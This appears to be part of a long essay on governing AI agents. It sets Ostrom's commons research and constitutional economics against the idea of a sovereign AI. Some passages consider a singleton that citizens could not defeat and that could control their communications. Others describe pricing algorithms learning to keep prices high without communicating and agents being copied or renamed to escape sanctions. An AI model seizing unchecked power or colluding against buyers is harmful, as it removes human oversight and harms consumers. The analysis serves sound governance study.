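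Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal of this kind that applies five of the principles. It holds persistent operators responsible rather than agents, because agents are too easy to copy or replace. The principles are still hypotheses about AI agents and need to be tested by experiment. Experiments alone cannot settle the principle about human direction, because they can show whether agents keep to a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

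### With and without a backstop

Human direction implies that somebody has the authority to direct, and proposals for rules differ over how much authority that should be. In one version, nobody has final authority and agents rely on mutual adjustment alone. They choose their partners, remember who cheated and refuse to deal with cheats. The other version adds a central authority that steps in when mutual adjustment fails.

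Miller and Drexler come closest to the first version, though even their markets rest on a minimal "legal" framework that the computer system enforces. Tomašev and colleagues belong with the second. Their market has a central directory and a general pause mechanism, and regulators outside it have powers over liability, insurance and excessive concentrations of computing power. They name the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield as a precursor; she and Koh outlined an economy of autonomous agents in 2025. Hadfield's earlier work with the political scientist Barry Weingast suggests a position in between. In their model of legal order, a shared institution decides what counts as a breach and ordinary people do the punishing, so the institution doesn't have to enforce the rules itself.

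Mutual adjustment can go wrong even when nobody cheats, so refusing to deal with cheats cannot prevent every failure. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs tracked each other's prices in 2011 until an out-of-print biology book cost $23,698,655.93. Any person would have spotted that mistake, but agents can also settle less visibly on terms nobody chose, as when pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices high without communicating. Each owner authorises only their own agent's bargains, so nobody authorises the market price that thousands of bargains produce.

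People with weaker agents may not notice their disadvantage. Baronchelli cites a market that Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees, in which people with weaker agents got worse deals but rated them almost as fair as others rated theirs.

Baronchelli expects neither version to arrive by default. There may be several sovereigns instead of the one that the philosopher Hobbes wanted to end disorder. A few platforms would govern their own agents tightly, but nobody could settle disputes between them, even if each platform had an excellent register, ledger and off switch. If an agent on one platform sold bad data to an agent on another, the first platform might find that the seller had followed its rules while the second found that the buyer deserved a refund, and neither could bind the other. A court could hear the case, but only after somebody had pieced together two private sets of records.

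Baronchelli would give different powers to different institutions, as financial markets do, and would test the result by whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach an authority able to put it right. Mutual adjustment alone fails this test, as does a set of walled platforms. A backstop above the platforms could pass it, but a body that can halt every market holds a good part of a sovereign's power. Splitting the register, the judging and the power to halt among separate bodies would make their combined power harder to seize, but it would also slow the backstop in emergencies, when people most want one.

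### Where the two cases part

Some of the disagreement is about goals, but most of it is about how the world works.

1. Will one system pull far ahead? If it does, rules bind it only for as long as it consents. The case for rules assumes that ability will stay spread among many owners, or at least that no one of them could defeat the rest.
2. Can rules hold without a ruler? Ostrom found communities that keep their own, while defenders of a singleton point to arms races.
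3. What should designers assume about whoever holds power? A sovereign's builders try to make it good, whereas constitutional economists in the tradition of James Buchanan write rules for rulers who may turn out bad.
4. Do errors stay local? Modular design contains a fault in one agent. It does much less when thousands of agents share the fault, and a technology that lets one person destroy a civilisation leaves nobody to learn from the mistake.
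5. Do sanctions work on software? An owner can copy an agent, rename it or delete it, so a penalty has to reach a person or organisation with something to lose.
6. Whom does the order serve in the end? Competition among agents may collapse into a few platforms, or it may continue and leave most people behind. A sovereign could prevent both, if it wanted to.

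## Shared resources governed without a sovereign

Much of the evidence that people can maintain shared rules without a ruler comes from pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. Economists call these common-pool resources because it is hard to keep people out of them and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Farmers who share a canal face much the same temptation as the players in the four-player game, yet some groups have kept their canals running for centuries.

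### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin illustrated what he called the tragedy of the commons with an imagined pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 but destroys grazing worth 200. The owner bears only 20 of that loss and comes out 80 ahead. If all ten add a cow, each gains 100 but loses 200 in grazing.

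Many analysts and officials concluded that users of a shared resource cannot escape the trap of overuse by themselves and need an outside authority to impose rules, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999). The other standard remedy was private ownership. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) traces how this consensus broke down in the 1980s, when researchers began to collect case studies of communities that ran their own resources. A group at Indiana University built a database of such cases to find out which rules worked best, but found that the long-lived systems had no particular rules in common.

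Ostrom (1990) therefore looked for more general features in *Governing the Commons*. She accepted that the trap exists, but objected to treating every shared resource as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, and to assuming that bargaining and enforcement cost nothing. Real herders, unlike Hardin's, talk to each other and can sometimes change the rules of the game they are in.

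### A canal system that lasted and a fishery that didn't

In May 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia, Spain, met at a monastery to agree on written regulations. They settled who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals, which officials they would elect and what fines they would charge. Ostrom uses the Valencian canals as one of her main examples of lasting self-government.

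The right to water goes with the land. When water is reasonably plentiful, farmers along a canal take it in a fixed order, and each may use as much as the crops need without wasting any. A farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. This order makes cheating easy to spot, because the next farmer in line is waiting nearby to start and notices if the one ahead takes too long. The one ahead makes sure the neighbour doesn't start early. Both are there anyway, so watching each other takes almost no extra effort.

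The farmers on each canal elect an official called a syndic, who runs it with the help of guards. On Thursday mornings the syndics sit as a court outside the city's cathedral. There are no lawyers. The presiding officer questions the parties in public, and the court decides on the spot, without the syndic whose canal is involved. Any fine follows that canal's own rules. The farmers govern themselves in that they write and apply the rules, but they still have a state above them, and Spanish law recognises the court.

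The fishery at Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, is one of the failures in the same book. In the 1970s the government encouraged fishers to build trawlers. The first ones did well, which attracted more. The law told trawlers to stay at least three miles from the shore, but nobody enforced it, and the trawlers fished the same waters as the small boats. Tourism then brought charter boats, spear-fishers and part-timers. A local cooperative tried to mediate between the small boats and the trawlers, but disbanded in 1983. By then the groups had no agreed limit on who could fish and no forum that they all accepted.

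Fishers at Alanya, further along the coast from Bodrum, managed to share their fishery under the same Turkish state, so the state alone does not explain Bodrum's trouble. They drew lots for named fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, which gave everyone a turn at the best places. Unrestrained fishing had earlier led to hostility and sometimes violence there too, and the system took about a decade of trial and error to work out. But the Alanya fishers were a single, fairly uniform group, while at Bodrum new kinds of users arrived faster than anyone could bring them into an agreement.

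### The eight design principles

Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases like these, features that lasting institutions tend to have and failed ones tend to lack. She assumed that people will often restrain themselves if they are fairly sure that most others are doing so too. The principles help by giving them good reason to expect this.

Cox and colleagues tested the principles against published cases, after splitting three of the principles into two parts each. A case fits a principle if the community succeeded with the feature the principle describes or failed without it.

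| Principle | How it helps | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Those who hold back know that outsiders will not take what they leave | Who may use it: 53 of 63. Where the resource ends: 29 of 42 |
| Rules suited to the place, with costs in line with benefits | People keep rules that make sense locally and accept burdens that seem fair | Local fit: 25 of 30. Costs and benefits: 20 of 22 |
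| Users can help change the rules | They know the conditions and see first when these change | 36 of 49 |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Cheating becomes visible, and monitors have a reason to do their job | Monitors exist: 50 of 63. They are accountable: 35 of 38 |
| Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated or serious offences | A first offender stays in the community, while a persistent one pays heavily | 25 of 36 |
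| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Quarrels end before they wreck cooperation | 32 of 42 |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Officials do not overturn what users have agreed | 35 of 51 |
| Nested layers of organisation | Small groups handle local matters, larger bodies handle what crosses between them | 34 of 51 |

Two forests in the hills of Nepal show what accountable monitoring means. In one, the households hired two guards, paid them from their own contributions and checked their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards and the villagers had no say over them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber. But the municipality responsible for the second forest had also banned all harvesting, including the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always collected, so it is hard to tell whether the unsuitable rules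 or the unaccountable guards did more damage.

The value of sanctions also depends on context. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, in western India, had graduated penalties on paper, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well. In a district of western Zimbabwe, however, people preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus about water rather than set up penalties. The village that seemed to manage its water best was also known for its savings clubs, shared labour and frequent parties. A group whose members depend on one another in many ways may need few formal sanctions, because an offender stands to lose much more than a fine.

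### How well the principles stand up

Cox and colleagues examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and graded each one's support for the principles from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine of the studies were mainly theoretical and averaged 2.33, so most of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork. Support did not differ significantly between forests, fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures.

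The 77 individual cases are more informative because they include failures. Communities succeeded in 27 of 28 cases where monitors answered to the users, compared with 2 of 10 where they did not. The gap is much smaller for nested layers, where 27 of 40 communities with them succeeded, compared with 4 of 11 without, and the association was not statistically significant at the 5% level. With graduated sanctions, 13 of 20 communities succeeded, compared with 4 of 16 without. Each of the eight principles has at least twice as many cases supporting it as contradicting it, and the evidence is strongest for accountable monitoring and for a match between costs and benefits.

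There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Most case studies mention only some of the principles, so the finding on the match between costs and benefits rests on 22 of the 77 cases. The coders also relied on each author's own account, and an author describing a thriving fishery may be inclined to look for the features that are supposed to make fisheries thrive. Cause and effect can also be reversed. In a statistical study of 95 Indian forests, those with a guard were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once their forests were in trouble. By contrast, a study of 48 irrigation systems found more cooperation where there was a guard.

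Cox and colleagues accept that the list of eight principles is incomplete. Access to markets, for example, can undermine a community that followed all eight while it was isolated, because people who can earn a living elsewhere have less reason to look after the resource. The researchers recommend treating the principles as conditions that make success more likely but do not guarantee it.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

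Field cases differ in too many ways at once, so Ostrom and the economists Walker and Gardner studied the problem in the laboratory. The title of their paper, *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. Groups of eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one that paid less per token as the group put more into it, much as each extra boat in a fishery lowers everyone's catch. An earlier version, *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1991), lists the conditions they compared: talk alone, either once or repeatedly; sanctions alone; and talk combined with the possibility of sanctions. To sanction someone, a player paid a fee and the other player lost a larger sum.

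Groups with large endowments that could neither talk nor sanction each other earned only about a fifth of what they could have made from the shared resource. Sanctions alone raised earnings somewhat, but the fees and fines used up most or all of the gain. Players also fined each other more than standard theory predicts, occasionally out of revenge. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt a sanctioning system did best, earning about 90% of the maximum even after paying for the sanctions, which they rarely had to use. This doesn't quite prove that choosing the sanctions made the difference, because groups that were already more cooperative may have been more willing to adopt them.

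Groups can manage a shared resource surprisingly well by talking, even when nothing enforces their agreements. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman 2014) describes experiments in which players could talk before every round but could not make binding promises. When each player had 10 tokens, groups came close to 100% of the best possible return, but with 25 tokens each they reached about 60%. Players with more tokens can do more damage by cheating, which seems to make their agreements more fragile.

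Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, took a less favourable view of punishment. Much of the evidence for peer punishment comes from games like the four-player one, where every token contributed is worth the same to the group. They tested punishment in a setting where the value of each contribution changes with the total, which they consider more realistic. Punishment increased neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not the players could also talk, while talk and informal agreements worked significantly better. Both experiments suggest that people need to reach an agreement and that punishing one another without one achieves little, but their results differ on whether punishment adds anything once an agreement exists.

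In both experiments, the experimenter acted as an authority who decided who took part, recorded every move correctly and paid everyone what they had earned. Nobody could steal another player's tokens or come back under a new name. Farmers who share a canal have to arrange most of this themselves.

### Community monitors in six countries

Communities that set up monitoring on their own might have looked after their resources anyway. To address this problem, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, ran randomised trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. They introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others.

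The resources were groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, surface water in China and forests in the other three countries. In most places the programme began with community workshops. Local monitors then received training and some payment, reported monthly or quarterly for at least a year, and shared their findings with neighbours through leaflets or meetings. The researchers checked the results with physical measures, such as the wells' electricity use, pollutants in the water and forest loss.

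Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased people's knowledge of it and satisfaction with it. Purohit, who summarised the trials for the research network EGAP under the same title, reports that the effects were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring did not consistently make people more willing to protect the resource. Willingness rose in Liberia but fell in Peru, where the main threat was outsiders cutting down trees on indigenous land.

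In five of the countries, at least 80% of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter. Brazil was the exception. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* links the low take-up to the difficulty of coordinating, either among local leaders or across the community. The communities that most need monitoring to solve a coordination problem may therefore be the least able to adopt it.

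The trials are the best causal evidence on any of the eight principles, but they tested only one, for about a year and with outside money and training, whereas a farmer in Valencia could expect to deal with the same neighbours for life. The trials' modest effects may therefore understate what a mature institution does, or the impressive case studies may overstate it. The wider evidence does not show which. *Citizen engagement in public services in low‐ and middle‐income countries* (2019), a systematic review, found that community management of natural resources improved incomes by 0.08 of a standard deviation and yields by 0.24. Both effects are small. The income estimate comes from three studies and the yield estimate from two, and most research on the subject used designs that were open to bias.

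### From canals to cities

A single canal is one decision centre. The claim that many such centres can form an orderly whole comes from a different debate, over metropolitan government in the United States. In the mid-twentieth century, reformers thought that metropolitan areas had far too many governments. They saw the overlapping cities, counties and special districts as chaotic and wanted to merge them. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in 1961 that the overlap might be a working system, which they called polycentric.

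They argued mainly that no single size of government suits all the different public services people want. A neighbourhood may be the right unit for a playground, and a whole river basin for flood control. A small town can also decide what police service it wants and pay a larger neighbour to supply it, which gives the town economies of scale while it stays small. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, adds that negotiation between units is costly. A polycentric system may save money on producing services while spending more on negotiation.

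Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the idea on the police, starting in Indianapolis in the 1970s. They compared neighbourhoods served by small independent departments with similar neighbourhoods served by the large city force, and later extended the work to other metropolitan areas. For patrols, responding to calls and other direct services, small and medium-sized departments generally did as well as large ones or better, often at lower cost, contrary to what the reformers' view implied. Larger units made sense for crime laboratories, training and radio dispatch, which many small departments shared or bought from others. McGinnis reports that people in more polycentric areas were more satisfied with their safety and with relations between police and residents.

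The studies are good evidence against the belief that merging police departments always helps, but weaker evidence for fragmentation itself. Satisfaction is only one measure of policing, and people who choose to live in a small suburb may differ from people in the city in ways that matching does not control for. All these departments also worked under state and federal law and the same courts.

In 1972 Vincent Ostrom wrote that he and his co-authors had "seriously neglected", in their original theory, the general system of rules within which the many centres operate. They had thought of government mainly as a supplier of services. Whether a metropolitan area can be polycentric at every level depends on whether many centres can also share the work of making and enforcing law, which can't be determined from a study of police patrols.

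### McGinnis's six failures

McGinnis, a political scientist who worked with the Ostroms for decades, thinks every real polycentric system falls short of the ideal. He identifies six ways this tends to happen.

Structural inequity arises because some groups organise far more easily than others, and a system that rewards organising tends to favour them. For example, five chemical companies can easily agree on a lobbying position, while the fifty thousand people who live downwind of them may never meet.

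Polycentric systems also tend to change in small steps, because so many bodies can block a large change. McGinnis's example is American health care, which private and public entrepreneurs built programme by programme for particular groups. Advocates of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, hoped it would be a first step towards covering everyone. Instead, its unexpectedly high cost created opposition to any expansion, and people who already had cover became wary of reforms that might disturb it.

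A third failure is complexity. New bodies keep appearing and few disappear, until citizens can't work out whom to approach or whom to blame. A voter angry about a polluted river may find that the city, the county, a water district and two state agencies each have some responsibility for it. This undermines one of the main attractions of a polycentric order, that people with a problem can turn to several places for help.

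Deep structural fissures, as McGinnis calls them, appear when each sector becomes so intricate that it coordinates only within itself. Health officials might work well with hospitals, for instance, but hardly at all with the housing officials responsible for the damp buildings that make people ill. McGinnis calls ordinary coordination failure, a more general problem, the "Achilles' heel" of polycentric governance. Coordination benefits everyone, including those who do nothing to bring it about, so a system of many centres tends to undersupply it for the same reason that players in the four-player game withhold their tokens.

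The last failure is a lack of normative clarity. Few people will campaign for economies of scale. More seriously, people can use the freedom to organise for good or bad purposes, and some groups will cooperate to exploit others. A fishing village can follow all eight design principles and use its organisation to keep a poorer village out of the bay.

McGinnis presents the six failures as tendencies and does not estimate how common or severe they are. He still favours polycentric governance because he thinks people can use one part of the system to repair another. Citizens who cannot beat a monopoly in the market may be able to beat it in court or at an election. This remedy requires the parts to be reasonably independent. If the monopoly has bought the newspapers and paid for the judges' election campaigns, citizens may do no better in court or at an election than they did in the market.

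### How far the evidence reaches

Ostrom chose many of her best-known cases because they had lasted, which is a sensible way to learn what lasting institutions look like but can't show how often communities succeed. For every canal court that survived from the Middle Ages, dozens of other arrangements may have collapsed and left no records. Later reviews include more failures, though researchers still choose which places to study. The evidence therefore refutes the claim that users can never govern a commons, but the success rate remains unknown.

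Most of the successful groups were also fairly small and stable. Their members knew one another, depended on the resource and expected their children to depend on it too. Critics whom Cox and colleagues discuss argue that this mutual vulnerability explains more than the design principles do, because it is what allows a group to adopt them. The Valencian system is larger than a village, so it divides its farmers among several canals, each with its own officials. But these farmers all live in one valley and farm the same way.

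The role of the state is harder to isolate. Outside authorities had not challenged the users' right to organise in 28 of 31 successful cases, but the same was true in 13 of the 20 failed cases for which there was information, so such tolerance is not enough for success. Many communities need more from the state. In northern New Mexico, irrigation communities still share water under agreements that territorial courts reached more than a century ago. At Chilika Lake, on India's east coast, there was no such settlement, and a conflict between traditional fishers and newcomers ended in 1999 with the shooting of four people.

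Outsiders can undo a commons even when its members manage it well. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, studied fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California who set up their own marine reserves. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, and stocks recovered quickly. News of the recovery spread along the coast and attracted poachers, whom the fishers had no power to exclude. Once the poachers were taking the fish, the local people stopped following their own rules. The reserves might have survived if a higher authority had been willing to back them.

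Evidence about large polycentric systems is much thinner than the evidence about single commons. Cox and colleagues think that several of the principles, such as fair sharing of costs and cheap dispute resolution, could plausibly apply at larger scales, but they did not test this. *Scale and co-management outcomes* (2019), a study of forests in Ghana, points out that most studies look at one level of organisation at one point in time. Such studies can't show how the levels affect each other. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture, Ostrom (2009) cites large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world that challenge the presumption that governments always do better than users, but these studies compare separate commons and don't show how well many commons work together as one system.

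The large systems that people have studied as wholes, such as American metropolitan areas, have a central authority somewhere in them. McGinnis's example of success is the reduction of industrial pollution in the United States. Some states passed strict laws, while poorer ones offered lax standards to attract factories. National regulation then set a minimum for every state. Above that minimum, campaigners embarrassed polluters, consumers began to care, and companies started to compete over how green they were. Many centres contributed to the reduction, but competition between states became safe only after the national government set the minimum. Cases like this support an order of many centres with a central backstop, but offer little support for an order without one, because researchers have hardly any modern examples of that to study.

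## What constitutional economics says about rules and rulers

Constitutional economics, which grew out of work by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, is mainly about the general system of rules that Vincent Ostrom thought he had neglected. Researchers in the field study how self-interested people would choose the rules they live under, and what limits they would set if they expected their rulers to abuse power.

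### Agreeing on rules before knowing who will gain

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock distinguish between choosing rules and making decisions under them. Card players can agree before the deal whether aces are high. Once they have seen their cards, each prefers the rule that helps their own hand, so agreement is much harder.

Suppose ten companies share a data centre that is sometimes full. On a busy day each wants its own job to run first, so no allocation will please all ten. But if they are choosing a queueing rule for the next five years, none knows how often its own jobs will be urgent, so each has a selfish reason to want a rule that works well for the average member.

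*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter in which Buchanan and Tullock set out this argument, also lists the conditions that must hold for a member to gain by pushing for a biased rule. The member would have to foresee which issues will come up and how they would turn out under each rule. The gains on those issues would have to exceed the losses on all the others, and everyone else would have to agree to the rule. A member can rarely count on all these conditions.

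The argument fails when people can predict which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance to a society divided into permanent coalitions, one clearly dominant, because that group has no economic reason to share power equally. If one of the ten companies owned most of the machines and expected to keep them, it would prefer a queue that favours owners. By the same reasoning, AI developers should find it easier to agree on common rules while they are all unsure who will lead.

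An agreement can also weaken when the parties' relative strength changes. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan imagines two people who would end up with 10 and 2 units of goods if they fought. They agree not to fight and, because they no longer waste anything on attack and defence, have 15 and 7. Years later the second person has become as strong as the first, and a fight would leave them with 6 each. The agreement now gives the second person only 1 unit more than fighting would, so the first may offer to move to 13 and 9 to keep the peace. A constitution for AI agents and their owners might need this kind of renegotiation often, because their relative strength can change within months.

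### How many members must consent

People choosing rules must decide how many members have to consent to a decision. Buchanan and Tullock weigh two costs that a single member expects to bear. The external cost is what the member loses when others make decisions against its interests. It falls as more people must consent, and reaches zero under unanimity, because the member can then veto anything harmful. The decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises as more people must consent.

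Let *x* be the share of members whose consent is needed, and suppose the external cost is 100(1 − *x*)² and the decision cost is 50*x*². The total cost is lowest where a small increase in *x* reduces the external cost by as much as it raises the decision cost. That happens when 200(1 − *x*) = 100*x*, so *x* = 2/3.

| Share who must consent | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
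| Almost nobody (*x* near 0) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Half (a bare majority) | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Two thirds | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| Three quarters | 6.3 | 28.1 | 34.4 |
| Everyone | 0 | 50 | 50 |

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, a bare majority has no special status, and the best rule depends on what is at stake. If a decision could take members' property and the external cost were 1,000(1 − *x*)², the best share of members to require for agreement would rise to about 95%. A group should therefore have different rules for different kinds of decision, which is what Buchanan and Tullock mean when they say it is rational to have a constitution.

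Faster bargaining also moves the best rule towards unanimity. If software agents could negotiate at a fifth of the cost, so that the decision cost fell to 10*x*², the best share would be 91% and the total cost would fall to 9.1. Requiring unanimity would raise the total only to 10. This suggests that it would be practical for groups represented by AI agents to give many more people a veto.

But the formula leaves out hold-outs, and faster bargaining does not remove them. Under unanimity, the group needs every member's consent, so any member can withhold it until the others hand over most of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock think this could make agreement in a large group almost impossible, so agents that negotiate faster might only reach deadlock sooner. Under a 90% rule, the others can seek someone else's consent instead. If hold-outs added 20 to the cost of unanimity in the fast-bargaining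 case, the total would be 30, while a 90% rule would still cost about 9.

Smaller groups also reduce decision costs. A majority takes 51 people in a group of 100 and 501 in a group of 1,000, although a bad decision may hurt each person just as much in either group. Buchanan and Tullock therefore favor the smallest unit that still contains most of the effects of its decisions. If people can also move between units, nobody has to put up with losses greater than the cost of leaving. The Ostroms make a similar case for having many local governments.

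The top row of the table describes a group in which any member can commit everyone, as if each resident could order repairs to their own street at the city's expense. This is easily confused with dictatorship, but a single road commissioner would cost the residents less. Buchanan and Tullock accept that a dictator would be most efficient if decision costs were all that mattered, and that the case would be stronger if people could be sure the dictator would stay benevolent. The argument for a sovereign AI relies on this assurance. Without it, a dictator might impose any cost on the governed, and no voting rule could limit that cost.

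### Designing for knaves

Constitutional economists generally refuse to assume a benevolent ruler. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Buchanan and the economist Geoffrey Brennan model government as a monopolist that collects as much tax as it can. They call this government Leviathan, after Hobbes's book. According to *Leviathan Models of Government*, an entry in The Encyclopedia of Public Choice, they assume that voters have lost control because most have little reason to study policy, misjudge what they pay, and face politicians who collude.

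The idea is much older. Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, reports the maxim that, in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He finds it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics" but "false in fact", and explains this partly by the way people behave worse in groups. Concern for their honour restrains individuals, but party members can count on their own side's approval for whatever serves the party. An assembly also follows its majority, so the whole body will act selfishly even if self-interest sways only the majority.

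Brennan and Buchanan defend the maxim in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their later book *The Reason of Rules*. They compare a constitution to a building contract. A client who hires a builder probably thinks the builder is honest, but still has the contract written as if the builder were a rogue, because its purpose is to protect the client against dishonesty.

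They also argue that harm rises faster than misconduct. Suppose the harm a monopolist does equals the square of the output it holds back, and that half of all monopolists hold back 10 units while the other half are public-spirited and hold back nothing. The average monopolist holds back 5 units, which would do 25 units of harm, but the average harm is 50 because each monopolist in the first half does 100. Anyone who designs rules for the average character will therefore underestimate the damage.

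This is a good argument for pessimism, but it doesn't justify designing for the worst ruler. In the example, a monopolist who held back about 7 units would do the average amount of harm, so a designer should assume a ruler who is worse than average but better than the worst. Brennan and Buchanan say only that the right model lies somewhat closer to the worst case than the average does.

A few selfish people can make everyone else defensive. In one of Brennan and Buchanan's examples, a mildly generous player cooperates only if it expects about 90% of the others to do so. Positions of power also tend to go to those who want them most, much as a monopoly licence at auction goes to the bidder who plans to exploit it hardest. The builders of a sovereign AI might reply that they would avoid this problem by designing its character themselves, but they would have won their own race for power to be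 in that position.

Rules that stop a bad ruler can also stop a good one from doing something useful. Brennan and Buchanan concede that a constitutional ban on budget deficits might prevent a wise government from steadying the economy. Suppose a ruler has a 95% chance of being good, and limits would prevent a loss of 100 if the ruler turned out bad. The limits prevent an average loss of 5, so they are worth having if they would cause a loss of less than about 5.3 under a good ruler. A bad ruler that nobody can remove could do so much damage that limits would be worthwhile even if they severely hindered a good one. But if Bostrom is right that some technology could destroy civilisation by default, limits that kept a good ruler from stopping it could be just as disastrous. Worst-case reasoning therefore doesn't settle whether to build a sovereign, because the worst case could come from either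 a bad ruler or a technology that no ruler was able to stop.

*Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* goes further and argues that every existing defence of the self-interest model fails, including the one based on rising harm. Even if the paper is right, people could still want safeguards against bad rulers, but they would have to estimate how common bad rulers are and what drawbacks the safeguards have. Farrant and Paganelli call Hume's maxim the classic statement of worst-case thinking, but a case in his own essay fits it awkwardly. The House of Commons controlled the money and so could have seized all the power in the British constitution, but it did not. Hume thought this was because most members stood to lose personally, since the Crown had many offices to give them. He also counted on help from the "honest and disinterested" members, so even his own solution doesn't rely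 only on self-interest.

### A referee with force

Buchanan distrusted rulers but still wanted a central authority. He explicitly rejected anarchy, as noted in a Liberty Fund discussion of his work. In *Constitutional Contract*, another chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, he distinguishes the protective state, which enforces the rights people have agreed on, from the productive state, which supplies public goods, such as roads, that people choose together through a legislature.

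Buchanan compared the protective state to a referee. Two boys divide their marbles, agree on the rules of a game and ask a third person to enforce them. The referee doesn't decide who owns which marbles or what the rules are. Buchanan thought that two people might keep such an agreement without a referee, since each knows that cheating would end it. In a large group, one person's cheating hardly affects what the others do, so many people will cheat unless someone enforces the rules.

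Enforcing rules requires force, and Buchanan saw no obvious and effective way to restrain whoever has it. Weingast later described the problem as a trade-off, in which a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. Apolte (2007), in *Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)*, considers this problem still unsolved. *The Protective State* argues that the danger arises even when the state does only its legitimate work. Officials have to interpret the rules, for instance, and their work gives them skills and equipment for coercion that they can use for other purposes.

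Buchanan's ideal protective state would establish whether someone had broken a rule and apply the penalty automatically, without exercising judgement. He suggested that people might program this enforcement in advance. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents with different owners. Human founders write a constitution as smart contracts, which the agents cannot alter. It sets, for example, minimum deposits, how many agents must take part in a vote, and when the system freezes suspicious activity. Within those limits, the agents vote on budgets, deadlines and quality standards, and their decisions also become code. Software can then block a forbidden action instead of relying on the agent to follow a rule in its prompt. People settle disputes, and the agents' owners bear the penalties.

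In Ruan and Zhang's design, agents choose within the rules but have no part in choosing the constitution. Buchanan and Tullock would require everyone to agree to it. Leaving the agents out is reasonable if only their owners' interests count, but then the owners need to agree, and owners who join later have to start from terms the founders wrote. Ruan and Zhang also assume that most owners are reasonable, which is risky by Hume's standard.

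AgentCity gives some power to "clerk" agents, which the system supplies and the other agents do not elect. The four kinds of clerk register members, run debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into code. Clerks cannot vote, and people can review what they do, but a clerk could still change the law by writing code that differs slightly from what the agents had agreed. Ruan and Zhang leave making these roles elective to future work. Most existing systems have no such constitution. Ruan and Zhang cite a survey of 52 designs for groups of language-model agents, in which 68% left decisions to a dictator or a simple plurality vote.

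### What makes a ruler keep the rules

Code on a blockchain binds agents only while the people who run the blockchain keep running that code. States have the same problem, because no higher authority makes a government obey its own constitution. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* features a study of seventeenth-century England by Weingast and the economist Douglass North. They stress that the same rule works very differently depending on whether the sovereign can easily revise it. After the revolution of 1688, the king could no longer change the terms of his debts without Parliament's consent, and lenders trusted him with much more money.

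In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) explains how subjects can enforce such limits. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, who can remove the ruler only if both groups resist. Suppose each group has 8 units, the ruler can take 3 from either, and a group that resists loses 1.

If the ruler takes from both groups, each keeps 7 if they resist together and 5 if they give in. A group that resists alone ends with 4, so although both would like to resist, each needs to be confident that the other will join in. A clever ruler takes from only one group. The other still has its 8 and would lose 1 by helping the first group resist, so in a single round it stays out. The ruler can also give it 1 unit of the takings, raising its total to 9.

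The groups can overcome this if they expect to face the same ruler again. Each might help the other because it fears being the next victim, and a ruler who expects them to unite has no reason to take from either. But the opposite outcome is also stable. If one group is confident it will always be the ruler's favourite, it has no reason to help, and the ruler can keep robbing the other forever.

Weingast argues that a constitution helps by marking the point at which both groups should resist. "No tax without a vote in parliament" is a much better marker than "The government shall not act unfairly", because people will disagree about whether a given tax is unfair. The limits are then self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them. Rules that protect everyone in the same way should be easier to defend, since an attack on one group sets a precedent for attacks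 on the others.

The model implies that citizens can hold a sovereign AI to its promises only if they could defeat it by acting together. They would lose to a singleton, so they would gain nothing by agreeing on what counts as a breach. Against a weaker ruler, they would still have to notice a breach, tell one another about it and act before the ruler could respond, all of which would be harder if the ruler ran their communications.

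Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, apply similar reasoning to law in general. They argue that scholars who equate law with a government that can enforce its rules do not explain how legal order arises.

### Keeping a federation together

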